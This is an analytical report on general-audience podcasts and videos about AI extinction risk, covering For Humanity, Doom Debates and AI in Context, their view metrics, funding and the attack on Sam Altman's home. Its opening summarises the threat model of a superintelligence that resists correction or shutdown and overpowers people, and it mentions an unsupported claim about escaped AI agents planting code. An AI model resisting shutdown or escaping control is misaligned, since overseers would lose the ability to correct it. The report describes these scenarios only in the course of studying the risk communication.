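# Podcasts and videos about AI extinction risk for general audiences: how they are made, what they cost and whether they change minds

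## What these podcasts and videos are, and how their reach is counted

Since 2023 a small group of podcasters, YouTube hosts and campaigners has tried to warn people outside the AI field that advanced AI could kill everyone. Their work ranges from one-minute clips to hours-long interviews and documentaries shot with a professional crew. Most of the channels rely on donations.

The shows present this argument. AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at practically all mental work, and they may succeed within a few years. Nobody knows how to guarantee that such a system will pursue the goals its makers intended. If it pursues other goals, it will have reason to stop people from correcting it or switching it off. Because it is the better strategist, it will succeed, and people will not get a second try. On this view, everyone then dies, either because people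 are in the system's way or as a side effect of what it does.

Advocates differ in how much certainty they express about the risk. In a talk to other video makers, *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications* (2026), Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, put it at about 50 percent over roughly twenty years. He added that anything from 10 to 90 percent might be right. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem since the 2000s, gives no percentage in its 2024 communications strategy and claims that building such systems without solving the problem will kill everyone.

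Experts dispute both the danger and the dates. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the species. The article cites no survey to support "most", and someone could doubt that the danger is imminent but still worry a good deal about 2040. Among winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have publicly said that the safety community has the problem wrong, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have signed a public warning about extinction.

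### From future researchers to the general public

Robert Miles was making videos about AI safety years before the current wave. He began on Computerphile, a YouTube channel about computer science, and then started his own channel. Pour, in *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, called it the most popular series on the subject in late 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020), which makes grants to small projects on long-run risks, described Miles as the first skilled person in the field to work on video full time.

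The fund's reasons for backing him seem a little odd now. Oliver Habryka, who wrote the assessment, liked that Miles presented AI safety as a technical problem in computer science, kept it out of politics, and cared more about getting future researchers interested than about reaching the largest possible audience. Habryka thought there was at least a 5 percent chance that growth would be bad for the field at that point, because newcomers might make it harder to coordinate and might spread poor ideas.

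The tone changed in 2023. In March, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's best-known researcher, argued in TIME magazine that pausing AI development was not enough and that governments should shut it down. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page, the organisers wanted to make the worry easier to voice and to show how many experts shared it.

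John Sherman, a former television reporter in Baltimore, read the TIME article and by November 2023 had launched For Humanity, a podcast solely about extinction. In a profile that a friend wrote for Brockel Press, he says the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill everyone in as little as two to ten years. The May statement, which several of those makers signed, gives some support to the claim that they admit the risk, but it includes no date or probability, so the two-to-ten-year estimate must come from another source.

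Shapira, a software engineer and startup founder, began Doom Debates in mid-2024. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, opened its channel AI in Context on 9 July 2025 with Floyd's *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025). This video dramatises AI 2027, a scenario by forecasters that describes a few years of very fast AI progress. 80,000 Hours says the video has passed 10 million views.

By the spring of 2026, advocates were also recruiting people who already had audiences. The Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley. Its members had made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips, and they agreed to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society.

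MIRI has given the fullest explanation of why people who had spent years addressing specialists and officials turned to the general public. According to its own history, it spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community around existential risk, then moved to mathematical research on AI agents, and from 2017 to more engineering-heavy work. None of this was aimed at the public. That changed when the staff lost hope of solving the technical problem in time. Stewart, who had just joined the communications team, writes that they had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

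An agreement of that kind depends on politicians, and MIRI expects ordinary lobbying to reduce any bill to a weak compromise. Elected politicians want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as public demand for it grows. MIRI also thinks that approaching only policymakers is expensive and probably insufficient, partly because some of them lack the background to check the claims.

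Others turned to video for different reasons. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic who now runs the research group Palisade, told the fellows in Berkeley that the field had plenty of findings but too few people to explain them. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, told the Post there was a "massive awareness gap with the public". At 80,000 Hours, Chana and Aric explained in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the charity had been writing newsletters and articles for over a decade, but the world now watches video. The charity's aim also differs from MIRI's. Under the strategy it adopted in 2025, it communicates to show people why and how they can contribute to reducing the risks, which suggests that it wants to reach future colleagues at least as much as future voters.

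### What a video can be for

A video about AI risk may introduce newcomers to the subject, move people to act, or inform those who already work in the field. Makers often want to do all three at once, but a format that suits one purpose can be useless for another.

Short clips are mostly introductions. The host of The Inside View, an interview podcast on AI safety, made the case for them in *Why I'm posting AI-safety-related clips on TikTok*. Most outreach, he argued, goes to people who watch long videos on YouTube and misses the younger ones who get their information elsewhere. (When he later published figures on his own TikTok audience, 61 percent of it was over 35.)

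Some videos ask viewers to act. ControlAI worked with one creator on "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which asks viewers to write to their representatives. Campaigners call a direct request like this a call to action. It only works if the maker knows what to request, and fewer makers do than one might expect. The team behind AI in Context says in its *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) that it wants viewers to do something with what they have learned but isn't sure what.

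Long technical interviews serve people in or close to the field. Shapira says he looks for underrated thinkers who rarely give interviews and tries to spread their ideas. A few hundred of the right listeners might be enough for that purpose.

One person can also encounter several of these formats. MIRI imagines a newcomer who first hears of the risk on a talk show or social media, looks up a website or a book, and then subscribes to a newsletter for reminders. If people are persuaded this way, it will be hard to credit any single video with changing their minds.

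### Counting views, hours and downloads

The number that makers quote most is the view, one counted play of a video. It does not show how long or how attentively anyone watched. Nor is it a head count, since a person who plays five videos adds five views. Watch hours are the total time people spent playing a video. The watch percentage is the average share of a video's length that people play per view, and it ties the other two together:

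watch hours = views × length in hours × watch percentage

Take three invented videos with 100,000 views each.

| Invented video | Length | Watch percentage | Minutes per view | Watch hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 1 minute | 60% | 0.6 | 1,000 |
| Explainer | 10 minutes | 40% | 4 | about 6,700 |
| Interview | 120 minutes | 12% | 14.4 | 24,000 |

The explainer's 100,000 views of 4 minutes each come to 400,000 minutes, or about 6,700 hours. All three would tie in a ranking by views, but the interview has twenty-four times the clip's watching time, even though the interview has by far the lowest watch percentage.

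The percentages for the explainer and the interview are close to real figures. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) collected figures for a range of channels and assumed that people watch 33 percent of a video when its maker had not supplied data. The host of The Inside View objected in the comments that people watched about 40 percent of a good twelve-minute video of his, but an average of only 12 percent of his most viewed podcasts. He therefore thought the assumption overstated podcast watching about threefold.

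Even a correct average doesn't show how viewing time varied between viewers. In the invented interview, every viewer might have stayed for about 14 minutes, or ten in every hundred might have heard the full two hours while the other ninety left before the third minute. The watch percentage is the same in both cases, but only in the second did anyone hear a long argument through to the end.

The AI in Context team publishes more figures than most. By December 2025, the channel's first video had 8.9 million views, 1.4 million watch hours and a watch percentage of 29. That is about nine and a half minutes per view. Its second video had 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours, which is almost the same time per view. But the second video's watch percentage was 35, which a reader of the retrospective converted to about 13.5 minutes. These figures can't all describe the same set of plays. Perhaps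 someone took them from the dashboard on different days.

Subscribers are accounts that have chosen to follow a channel. The total builds up over years, so it is a poor guide to recent viewing. That first AI in Context video brought in about 197,000 subscribers, roughly one for every 45 views. Drew Spartz's channel Species has more than 300,000 subscribers and a single video with 10 million views, so most of those views can't have come from subscribers.

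Podcasts are counted in downloads. A download records that a device fetched an audio file, which nobody may have played. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira reports more than 20,000 YouTube watch hours and more than 10,000 podcast downloads a month. We can't add the two figures without guessing how much of each file people heard.

Makers can also buy views through advertising. The public view count combines these with organic views, which come from search, recommendations or sharing. The host of The Inside View proposed a rough test based on likes. He considered 50 likes on a podcast with 20,000 views, or 0.25 percent, twenty to forty times too low for a video without advertising, which implies a normal rate of 5 to 10 percent. The AI in Context videos drew likes on about 4 and 6 percent of views, so his benchmark may be a little high, but 0.25 percent is still far below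 those rates. Marcus Abramovitch replied that buying views isn't cheating, because the advertising is included in a channel's costs and may reach people who would never have found the video. That is a fair reply when judging value for money, but it doesn't help in estimating how many viewers cared.

Outsiders can check views and subscribers. Watch hours and watch percentages come from the makers' own accounts, at best as screenshots.

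### From exposure to policy

All of these units measure exposure, meaning that a video played and someone presumably saw it. Advocates hope for effects beyond exposure, and each of those needs separate evidence.

View counts don't measure whether a video changed what viewers believe, since people who already worry about AI are probably the most likely to click. Comparing people who saw a video with similar people who did not gives better evidence. Polls repeated over the years are a weaker substitute, because many other events can change opinions in the meantime.

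Action is what a viewer does after watching, such as writing to a lawmaker, giving money or changing careers. Letters are easy to count if someone records which video each writer came from. Career changes are harder to trace to one video because they can take years, and the person may have seen many others by then.

The AI in Context team says it has no good data on who is watching or whether the videos change behaviour. It guesses that an hour of video is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. By that estimate, 1.4 million watch hours could be worth about 470,000 hours of reading or fewer than 5,000.

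The effect on policy is the hardest step to trace, because a lawmaker who receives a thousand emails may vote the same way regardless or change position for unrelated reasons. The effect may also be the opposite of what was intended. Merve Hickok is president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI. In the Post article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished, she argues that the money pouring into the rival camps has polarised the field, so policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, resist it.

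## For Humanity: a weekly podcast grown through advertising

John Sherman worked as an investigative television reporter from 1998 to 2010 and won a Peabody Award, one of the main prizes in American broadcasting. He went on to run Storyfarm, a video agency in Baltimore. When he started For Humanity in late 2023, he had been worried about AI for less than a year, but he already knew how to make films and use them to sell things.

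The Apple Podcasts description of The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* calls it "the AI Risk Podcast for regular people". Sherman aimed the show at that audience from the start. He devoted episode 7, in December 2023, to what mothers thought about extinction. The AI Risk Network's online notes for the episode include a complaint about "30-something tech dudes" who act as if they had the public's permission.

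Most episodes are interviews of about an hour. Guests in 2026 have included Daniel Roher, who directed a documentary about AI, and Jim VandeHei, co-founder of the news site Axios. In April Sherman told Roher that he put the chance of doom at 75 to 80 percent within two to five years. By September his estimate had just fallen to about 70 percent from a high of 85, according to the episode notes in The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*. VandeHei put his below 50 percent. Shapira's estimate, 50 percent over twenty years, is also lower than Sherman's.

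The show now covers more than extinction, and several 2026 episodes are largely about data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. In May Sherman interviewed Elena Schlossberg, who has spent twelve years fighting data centres in northern Virginia, mainly over power lines and electricity bills. Partway through, he explained the extinction argument, which she had not heard laid out that way before. She doubted that AI would become self-aware, but she could imagine a system making a mistake so large and so fast that it ended mankind. Sherman then asked how people at one of her meetings would respond to a ten-minute talk on extinction.

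This seems a sensible way to meet people who would never look for a podcast about AI risk, though one guest who half agrees tells us little about her neighbours. (Sherman has also given time to the opposite worry, in The AI Risk Network's *Why Laws, Treaties, and Regulations Won't Save Us from AI*, where he and the journalist Jacob Ward discuss whether talking only about extinction puts the public off.)

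The show's written notes are more careful than its slogans. When a Texas farmer described a resolution his organisation had passed against data centres, the team added that it could not find a public copy. The team also noted that later reporting had not supported the politician Andrew Yang's claim on television about escaped AI agents planting code all over the internet.

For Humanity has rarely come out weekly, though the network calls it a weekly show. Episode 7 came out on 14 December 2023 and episode 84 on about 2 May 2026, an average of one episode every eleven days. The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* lists release dates three to seven weeks apart in the spring and summer of 2025.

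### Buying subscribers

Sherman grew the show in its early days with Louis Berman, a software executive who also lobbies for the campaign group PauseAI US. They founded Dads Against AGI, a company that funds media projects about the risk. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can. The company probably made its first application on Manifund, a charity that hosts public funding requests and passes donations on to projects, in the spring of 2025.

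The pair asked for money only to advertise on Google and YouTube, which would show the podcast to people chosen by their interests, behaviour and viewing habits. They wanted to reach parents, workers, young adults and older Americans, groups they thought other AI risk campaigns tended to miss.

Some of the advertising would promote full episodes. The rest would promote YouTube Shorts, the site's brief vertical videos, on subjects unrelated to AI. A Short might open with a meme, a life tip or a surprising fact and close with a few seconds of warning about AGI. The application calls this "stealth-style messaging" and presents it as a way around people's resistance to the subject. The team would move its spending towards whichever videos brought in the most subscribers.

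According to the application, some of these Shorts turned 20 to 30 percent of their viewers into subscribers. That would be far higher than the rate for AI in Context's first video, where new subscribers came to a little over 2 percent of views. The application doesn't name the Shorts or give their view counts, so nobody outside the team can check the figure. It may be right for a few Shorts with small audiences. "Viewers" could also mean people who had already clicked on an advert, who would be much more likely to subscribe than the average person who saw it.

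The same application gives inconsistent subscriber counts. According to the summary, the podcast recently passed 100,000 subscribers, but according to Sherman's biography, it has more than 50,000. The biography is probably left over from an older draft, because the pair also wrote that they needed at least ten times their current audience to reach 1,000,000, which only works from 100,000.

They wanted to reach a million subscribers within six to nine months, which meant gaining 100,000 to 150,000 a month. Elsewhere, the application gives a more modest goal of 100,000 extra subscribers in total. If a quarter of viewers really did subscribe, 3.6 million viewers would have been enough to reach a million. At AI in Context's subscription rate, they would have needed about 40 million views.

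| When | Subscribers claimed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Probably spring 2025 | 50,000 and 100,000 | Dads Against AGI |
| May 2025 | over 150,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| July 2025 | more than 200,000 | The AI Risk Network |

The July figure, a fifth of the target, comes from The AI Risk Network's *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, an advert for volunteer presenters. The nine months were not yet over, so a count from early 2026 would be a fairer test, but the channel was growing much too slowly to reach the target in time. From May to July it gained about 25,000 subscribers a month.

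Even so, 200,000 is a lot of subscribers for a show about human extinction, and they may have been gained cheaply. Dads Against AGI had raised about $30,000 in the year before it applied. If it spent all of that on advertising, and the advertising produced all 100,000 subscribers, each would have cost 30 cents. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true, and the founders may have put in their own money.

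It is harder to judge what such a subscriber is worth. The stealth method is designed to attract people who subscribe after watching a life tip, and they may have wanted more life tips. The subscriber total counts them the same as people who chose to hear more about AI risk after listening to an hour of Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wants general superintelligence banned. Watch hours per subscriber would show whether the people who came for life tips stayed for the interviews, but the application doesn't include watch hours.

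### A job at the Center for AI Safety, and four more shows

In May 2025 Sherman joined a much better-known employer, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the nonprofit that had organised the 2023 statement on extinction. He became its director of public engagement and national spokesperson. CAIS said in its press release, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, that he would launch a network of new podcasts that used humour and parental instinct to reach people outside universities and government. He would also run video advertising, work with influencers and organise in local communities.

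Sherman's tone in the press release was far less sober than that of the 2023 statement. He explained extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said the organisation was thrilled to have him.

Sherman did not hold the job for long, but public documents give only a rough date for his departure. Show notes from 12 May 2025 still list his CAIS title. The volunteer advert from before 16 July calls him president of The AI Risk Network and does not mention CAIS. The Center for AI Safety's advert for the same post, *Director of Public Engagement*, was online in September 2025, which suggests that the post was vacant by then. On 8 June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced Rochelle Nadhiri, formerly of Robinhood and Meta, as its head of public engagement. None of these documents gives a reason for Sherman's departure.

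The podcasts went ahead. The For Humanity channel on YouTube was due to become The AI Risk Network on 16 July 2025, under a Baltimore nonprofit called GuardRailNow. In its profile on a volunteering site, the network announced five podcast series for that summer and stressed that it was based in Baltimore rather than in "the bubbles of SF, DC and London".

| Show | Content | Latest dated sign of activity |
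|---|---|---|
| For Humanity | Sherman's interviews | Episode of 25 September 2026 |
| Warning Shots | Weekly discussion of AI news, with Sherman and Shapira | Episode 58, September 2026 |
| Am I? | Researchers on whether AI could be conscious | Autumn 2025 |
| Last Laugh | Comedians talking about AI | August 2025 |
| Unsafe Mode | Parents on what AI means for families | Call for presenters, July 2025 |

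*For Humanity* and the AI Risk Network's *Warning Shots* are both still running, but only *Warning Shots* keeps to a weekly schedule. It went from episode 8 on 7 September 2025 to episode 58 by late September 2026, which is fifty episodes in at most fifty-five weeks.

The status of the other three shows is less clear. The AI Risk Network's page for Last Laugh dates the second episode to 13 August 2025. The network also made an episode of Am I? about an Ohio bill that would declare AI not conscious. Either show may have continued after those episodes. The plan for Unsafe Mode was for volunteer parents to present it, giving an hour or two every other week, while staff sent them equipment, helped to book guests and edited the recordings. It may never have started, because a member of staff later counted four current podcasts at the network, not five.

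The advert for presenters said that Unsafe Mode, a new show on this channel, would have more than 200,000 subscribers on its first day. These were the channel's existing subscribers, none of whom had subscribed to a programme for parents.

The network's second Manifund application lists six team members. Sherman is executive director and presents For Humanity and Last Laugh. Caroline Little manages production, Deena Englander operations, and Sade McDougal the YouTube channel. Lindsay Langenhoven writes and edits, and Gerry Shom edits the videos.

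### Four months of money

In that second application, The AI Risk Network put its total funding to date at $198,728.20.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $160,000.00 | 81% |
| Louis Berman | $25,000.00 | 13% |
| Private donors | $13,824.38 | 7% |

(The three amounts add up to $96 more than the stated total.) About 93 percent of the money therefore came from Sherman's former employer and his co-founder. CAIS's support also seems to have continued in some form after his job ended, or at least the links to its website did. In September 2025 the notes to Warning Shots still linked to the site as a way for viewers to take action.

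The private donations look small beside the figure in the earlier application, where Dads Against AGI reported about $30,000 in a single year, mostly from listeners and subscribers. The later total may leave out money that went to the older company, or the $30,000 may include some of Berman's $25,000.

Ryan Kidd, who read the second application, asked what further donations would buy, since the network already had about $200,000. Langenhoven answered that new money would go towards salaries and advertising, and that the network was spending around $50,000 a month. At that rate, all the money it had raised to date would last just under four months.

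Yet it was still publishing in September 2026, fourteen months after the planned relaunch. At $50,000 a month, that would have cost $700,000. The network has since either found at least half a million dollars elsewhere or spent much less. I'd guess it spent less, because three of its shows are quiet. It sells paid newsletter subscriptions, but Sherman's public appeal, *Stand With Us In The Fight To Prevent Human Extinction*, had raised only $250 of a hoped-for $300,000 by June 2026, from one supporter.

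A channel with 200,000 committed followers would normally get more donations than that, even though many people who care about a subject never donate to it.

### Did the network buy its views?

Another reader of the second application, who signs as GV, noticed that many of the network's videos had "tons of views" and hardly any likes. Most other channels GV followed had about twenty times as many likes per view. GV wrote that it felt as if someone had bought the views, and asked the team to explain.

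Langenhoven replied that such ratios vary widely and that likes are optional and outside the team's control. She added that the network had recently put reach first, especially since the rebranding. She did not answer yes or no, but she had already told Kidd that donations would pay for advertising, among other things, and the first application was for advertising alone. The network very likely paid for some of its views through ordinary Google advertising. GV offered no evidence that the network had bought fake views.

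A low ratio of likes to views fits with heavy advertising, but it can't tell us how heavy. Organic viewers have chosen the video, and they press the like button more often than people who saw it as an advert. The total is a mixture of the two:

likes = organic views × organic like rate + paid views × paid like rate

Suppose a video has 20,000 views and 50 likes, and nobody who came through an advert liked it. If 5 percent of organic viewers liked it, 1,000 of them account for all 50 likes, and the other 19,000 views, or 95 percent, were paid. If only 1 percent did, there were 5,000 organic viewers and the paid share falls to 75 percent. Outsiders can see only the likes and total views, so they have to guess the organic like rate to estimate the paid share.

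The organic rate could well be low here, because people often listen to an hour-long interview while cooking or driving, and an older audience may be less used to pressing buttons. These factors might explain a ratio two or three times below normal, but probably not one twenty times below, if GV's rough comparison is about right.

Nor can the ratio separate an advert that people ignored from one that worked. A retired teacher who sees an advert for the podcast, watches forty minutes of it and talks about it at dinner is exactly the person Sherman wants, and she may leave no trace except one view. Someone who lets a Short play while looking for something else also leaves one view. (The same ambiguity makes bought views awkward in any comparison of what channels achieve per dollar.)

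The team could settle most of this itself, because YouTube shows channel owners how many views came from advertising and how long those viewers stayed. If people who arrived through adverts typically watched for ten minutes, the network would have a good answer to GV and a much better case for its next advertising budget than a subscriber count provides.

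## Doom Debates: a debate show paid for by its viewers

Liron Shapira, Sherman's colleague from Warning Shots, hosts Doom Debates. He invites well-informed people who think extinction is less likely than he does, asks them why, and tries to change their minds. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) says he was partly motivated by irritation at podcasts on which prominent people, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, dismissed the risk while the host agreed, and that he wanted a place to answer them.

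He originally planned to make a video version of his Twitter arguments, with a new stranger every week. He became more ambitious after debating some better-known opponents, including the economist Robin Hanson, and deciding that they argued no better than he did.

In a typical debate, Shapira takes the guest through what he calls the Doom Train, a series of claims that ends in extinction. The guest says which claim they reject, and the two argue about it. For *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026), recorded at a conference in Berkeley, Shapira cut the series to three claims: that godlike AI is coming soon, that nobody will manage to give the first such systems the right goals, and that even if somebody did, the world would settle into a deadly state. Audience members challenged him one at a time while the rest voted on when to replace the challenger.

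When a guest mostly agrees with him, as Yudkowsky does, Shapira estimates that the episode is about 80 percent interview and 20 percent debate. He also makes reaction episodes to answer people who never come on the show. In these he has argued against the investor Ben Horowitz's comparison of open-source AI with nuclear proliferation and the physicist Roger Penrose's views on machine consciousness.

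Other episodes are less structured. In Shapira's *Anthropic's New Hire Should Worry*, a livestream of more than two hours, one caller questioned whether one of his main arguments works, and another brought a riddle about a chicken. The team has recently added street interviews. These are probably the only format in which most of the speakers did not seek out the subject.

Shapira tries to keep the show entertaining. Robots sing a jingle that asks guests for their "P(Doom)", slang for the probability of catastrophe, and he has dressed as a policeman to arrest bad logic. By early June 2026, the Play Podcasts directory listed 167 episodes of *Doom Debates!*, including 42 from that year, or nearly two a week. Most last between fifty minutes and two hours.

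### Better guests, bigger audiences

Shapira hopes to make extinction risk a subject that influential people have to be able to discuss in public. He can't be counting on converting his guests, since he mentions in his summary of *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, an episode he made with the hosts of another podcast, that most of them never change their minds. A larger audience attracts better-known guests, who bring in more viewers. Eventually, Shapira argues, everyone will need a considered view on extinction, ideally one that goes beyond calling the risk meaningless or putting it below 1 percent. Lawmakers could then take the show's popularity as a sign of what the public wants.

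The guests have become better known. They now include the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt; Moshe Vardi, whom Shapira describes as a Turing Award winner; and Dean Ball, who worked on the White House's AI policy.

The audience's growth is harder to measure. In February 2026 Shapira reported about 2,000 watch hours per video and one or two videos a week, which comes to between 9,000 and 17,000 hours a month. By August the monthly total was over 20,000. Watch time had therefore grown by about 15 percent in six months if he was releasing two videos a week in February, or more than doubled if he was releasing one. The directory's count of nearly two episodes a week suggests the slower growth. Shapira expects the audience to grow ten to a hundred times larger within one to three years. Even tenfold growth in three years would mean doubling every eleven months.

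Shapira also reported 150,000 YouTube subscribers in February. If subscribers did all the watching, 20,000 hours a month would average eight minutes each. He calls his audience passionate and engaged, and that is probably true of some thousands of people, but most subscribers must rarely watch.

A more serious difficulty is that the people Shapira most wants to question have little reason to come. An academic or a blogger gets an hour to explain a position to listeners who care about it. The head of an AI company can already reach a much larger public, and would risk giving a bad answer that is widely shared. A bigger audience would make appearing more worthwhile but also increase the damage from a bad answer. Presidential candidates turn up to debates because voters notice when they don't, whereas OpenAI loses no customers when Altman ignores an invitation from Shapira. In February Shapira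 said that his public invitations to Altman and to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had met with "total radio silence".

The show could therefore keep attracting better guests for years without reaching the people who decide what gets built. Shapira responds that ignoring the show will one day look bad. That might happen if journalists and politicians begin asking executives why they declined to appear.

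Seeking attention can also hurt a show that needs serious guests. In the spring of 2026 Yudkowsky debated an anonymous "AI lab director" on the show for $10,000. The opponent interrupted, shouted and swore. *Please be serious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the episode reflected badly on Yudkowsky and probably on AI safety as a whole, because respected public figures choose carefully whom they appear with. If prospective guests reason the same way, a few such episodes could undo much of the show's work to attract them. Shapira and his producer returned to the debate in a livestream, *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026), billed as "by popular demand".

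The audience is also narrow. It is 96 percent male, and 80 percent live in the United States, Britain or Canada. Shapira thinks more women will watch as the guests become more famous. He wants to build "society-wide common knowledge" that serious people worry about superintelligence, and for that he needs viewers who would never look for a debate about it. A narrow audience may not matter much for his other aim, influencing technology executives and the people who argue with them on Twitter, where he says a few well-known founders have liked his posts.

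### From invitation to clip

Shapira's producer, Ori Nagel, does nearly everything except present the show. He worked in public relations and advertising, then spent a year on communications for ControlAI.

Much of the booking happens on Twitter (now X), because likely guests are there. When Shapira sees two people arguing, he quotes their posts and suggests that they continue on the show. He and Nagel also make mock trading cards with a person's photograph and the word "Invited", hoping that a hundred likes will make the invitation awkward to ignore. About one in ten people accept, and Shapira says that share is rising.

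Shapira's preparation varies a lot by guest. Before an episode with the economics blogger Noah Smith, he loaded thousands of words of Smith's posts into his podcast player to listen to. For a guest like that, he may spend eight hours or more listening during the week before. He also builds an outline of quotations so that he can ask about exact things the guest has said. He prepares this way for about half the episodes. An episode with the streamer Destiny needed much less preparation, because Shapira planned to walk him through the standard argument and see where he objected.

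This research is probably the most valuable part of the work. A guest who has given the same answer on ten friendly podcasts has to give a better one when the host already knows it and has a follow-up ready. The research also explains why some viewers tell Shapira he is a good interviewer, a compliment that surprised him.

A typical episode takes about twelve hours to edit. He and Nagel spend a couple of hours on the first minute because at least half the viewers leave during that minute. The people who stay must account for almost all the watch hours. Afterwards the team cuts clips and short TikTok videos to advertise the episode.

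### The 2026 budget

The show spends $150,000 a year on production, of which $120,000 is Nagel's salary and $30,000 goes to interns and other outside help. Interns earn $25 an hour, so the $30,000 would pay for at most 1,200 intern hours a year, or about 23 a week. At two episodes a week, the production budget comes to roughly $1,500 per episode.

Shapira took no income from the show in 2024 or 2025 and has promised to take none in 2026 or 2027. He told the video makers at his February talk that Relationship Hero, the relationship coaching company he runs, pays his bills.

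With the August figure for YouTube, the cost of an hour's watching is easy to work out:

$150,000 ÷ (20,000 hours × 12 months) ≈ $0.63 per watch hour

This leaves out the host's time, the audio version and marketing. If Shapira paid himself what he pays his producer, the cost would rise to about $1.13. People download the audio version more than 10,000 times a month. If each download led to half an hour of listening, which is a guess, the total would grow by 5,000 hours a month and the cost, with the host still unpaid, would fall to $0.50. The team pays for marketing when it has money to spare, and recently sponsored two conferences.

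YouTube advertising brings in about $5,000 a year, or roughly two cents per watch hour. Shapira has said he would need twenty-five times as many views for advertising to fund production. That would bring in about $10,000 a month at the rate he gave in February, enough for Nagel's salary but not for the interns.

Subscriptions to the show's newsletter bring in another $4,700 a year, the equivalent of about forty subscribers at $10 a month. Shapira had left this income out of his public accounts by mistake and added it in September. He had already concluded that small monthly payments would never cover the costs, so he asks for gifts of at least $1,000. People who give that much become "mission partners" and can join a private chat group, where they can see some episodes early and offer ideas about strategy.

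### One viewer gave most of the money

Viewers had donated more than $200,000 by August 2026. Shapira breaks the gifts down by size:

| Size of gift | Donors | Total from these donors |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 1 | $150,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 | $20,000 |
| $15,000 | 1 | $15,000 |
| $1,000 to $5,000 | 18 | $18,000 to $90,000 |
| $10 to $500 | 49 | $490 to $24,500 |

The true total must be between about $203,000 and $300,000, so the largest donor gave between half and three-quarters of it. Three-quarters is the better guess, because someone who had raised close to $300,000 would be unlikely to call it "over $200k".

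Shapira accurately calls the show almost entirely viewer-funded, but its funding is about as concentrated as that of The AI Risk Network, which had received 81 percent of its money from a single organisation. The other 69 donors to Doom Debates probably gave little more than $50,000 between them, which would fund the show for about four months.

The show also reached its present size because of a single gift. After Shapira had worked alone for a year, a viewer donated one Bitcoin, and he used the money to hire Nagel and build a studio. The donor is probably the one listed at $150,000, since no other gift comes near the price of a Bitcoin at the time. The show now has to raise money for Nagel's salary every year.

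In August, Doom Debates was $50,000 short of what it needed to reach the end of 2026. One viewer, Daniel Brockman, gave the whole amount, and the budget stayed at $150,000 a year. His gift covers four months at that rate, so the show will need more money in January. Shapira hopes that new sources of funding for work on AI risk will have appeared by then, though he said in February that his applications to large grant programmes had brought in little.

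Shapira says the show will go on if the money runs out. In the worst case, he would make it alone, with fewer episodes, lower quality and fewer prominent guests. This is believable because he made it that way for the first year. Losing the main donor would therefore probably shrink the show rather than close it. But the show would also lose the producer who finds its guests, and Shapira's plan for growth depends on them.

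The show's donor base seems to be broadening. Shapira counted 25 donors in February and 70 in August. Most of the new donors must have given small sums, but a show with 300 donors at $500 each could cover its costs and keep running if it lost any one of them.

Nothing suggests that the main donor has influenced what Shapira says, but donations may reward him for pleasing people who agree with him. The supporters he quotes already believe the danger is urgent, and they thank him for saying so. An episode that thrilled them and put off everyone else could raise more money than one that made a sceptic less sure. A large foundation might at least ask for evidence of how the show affects sceptics.

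### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire but injuring no one. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), he had travelled to the city to kill Altman, and he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. The federal complaint says police found a document on him that called for the killing of AI executives, and that he had written about "our impending extinction", as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported.

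The state charges include attempted murder. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May and is presumed innocent. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At a hearing in July, a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

The attack led to an argument about people who warn of extinction. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* reported that Moreno-Gama had been active two years earlier on an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the violence. Fox LA's report, which does not mention Doom Debates, added that nobody knew why he had turned from talk to violence.

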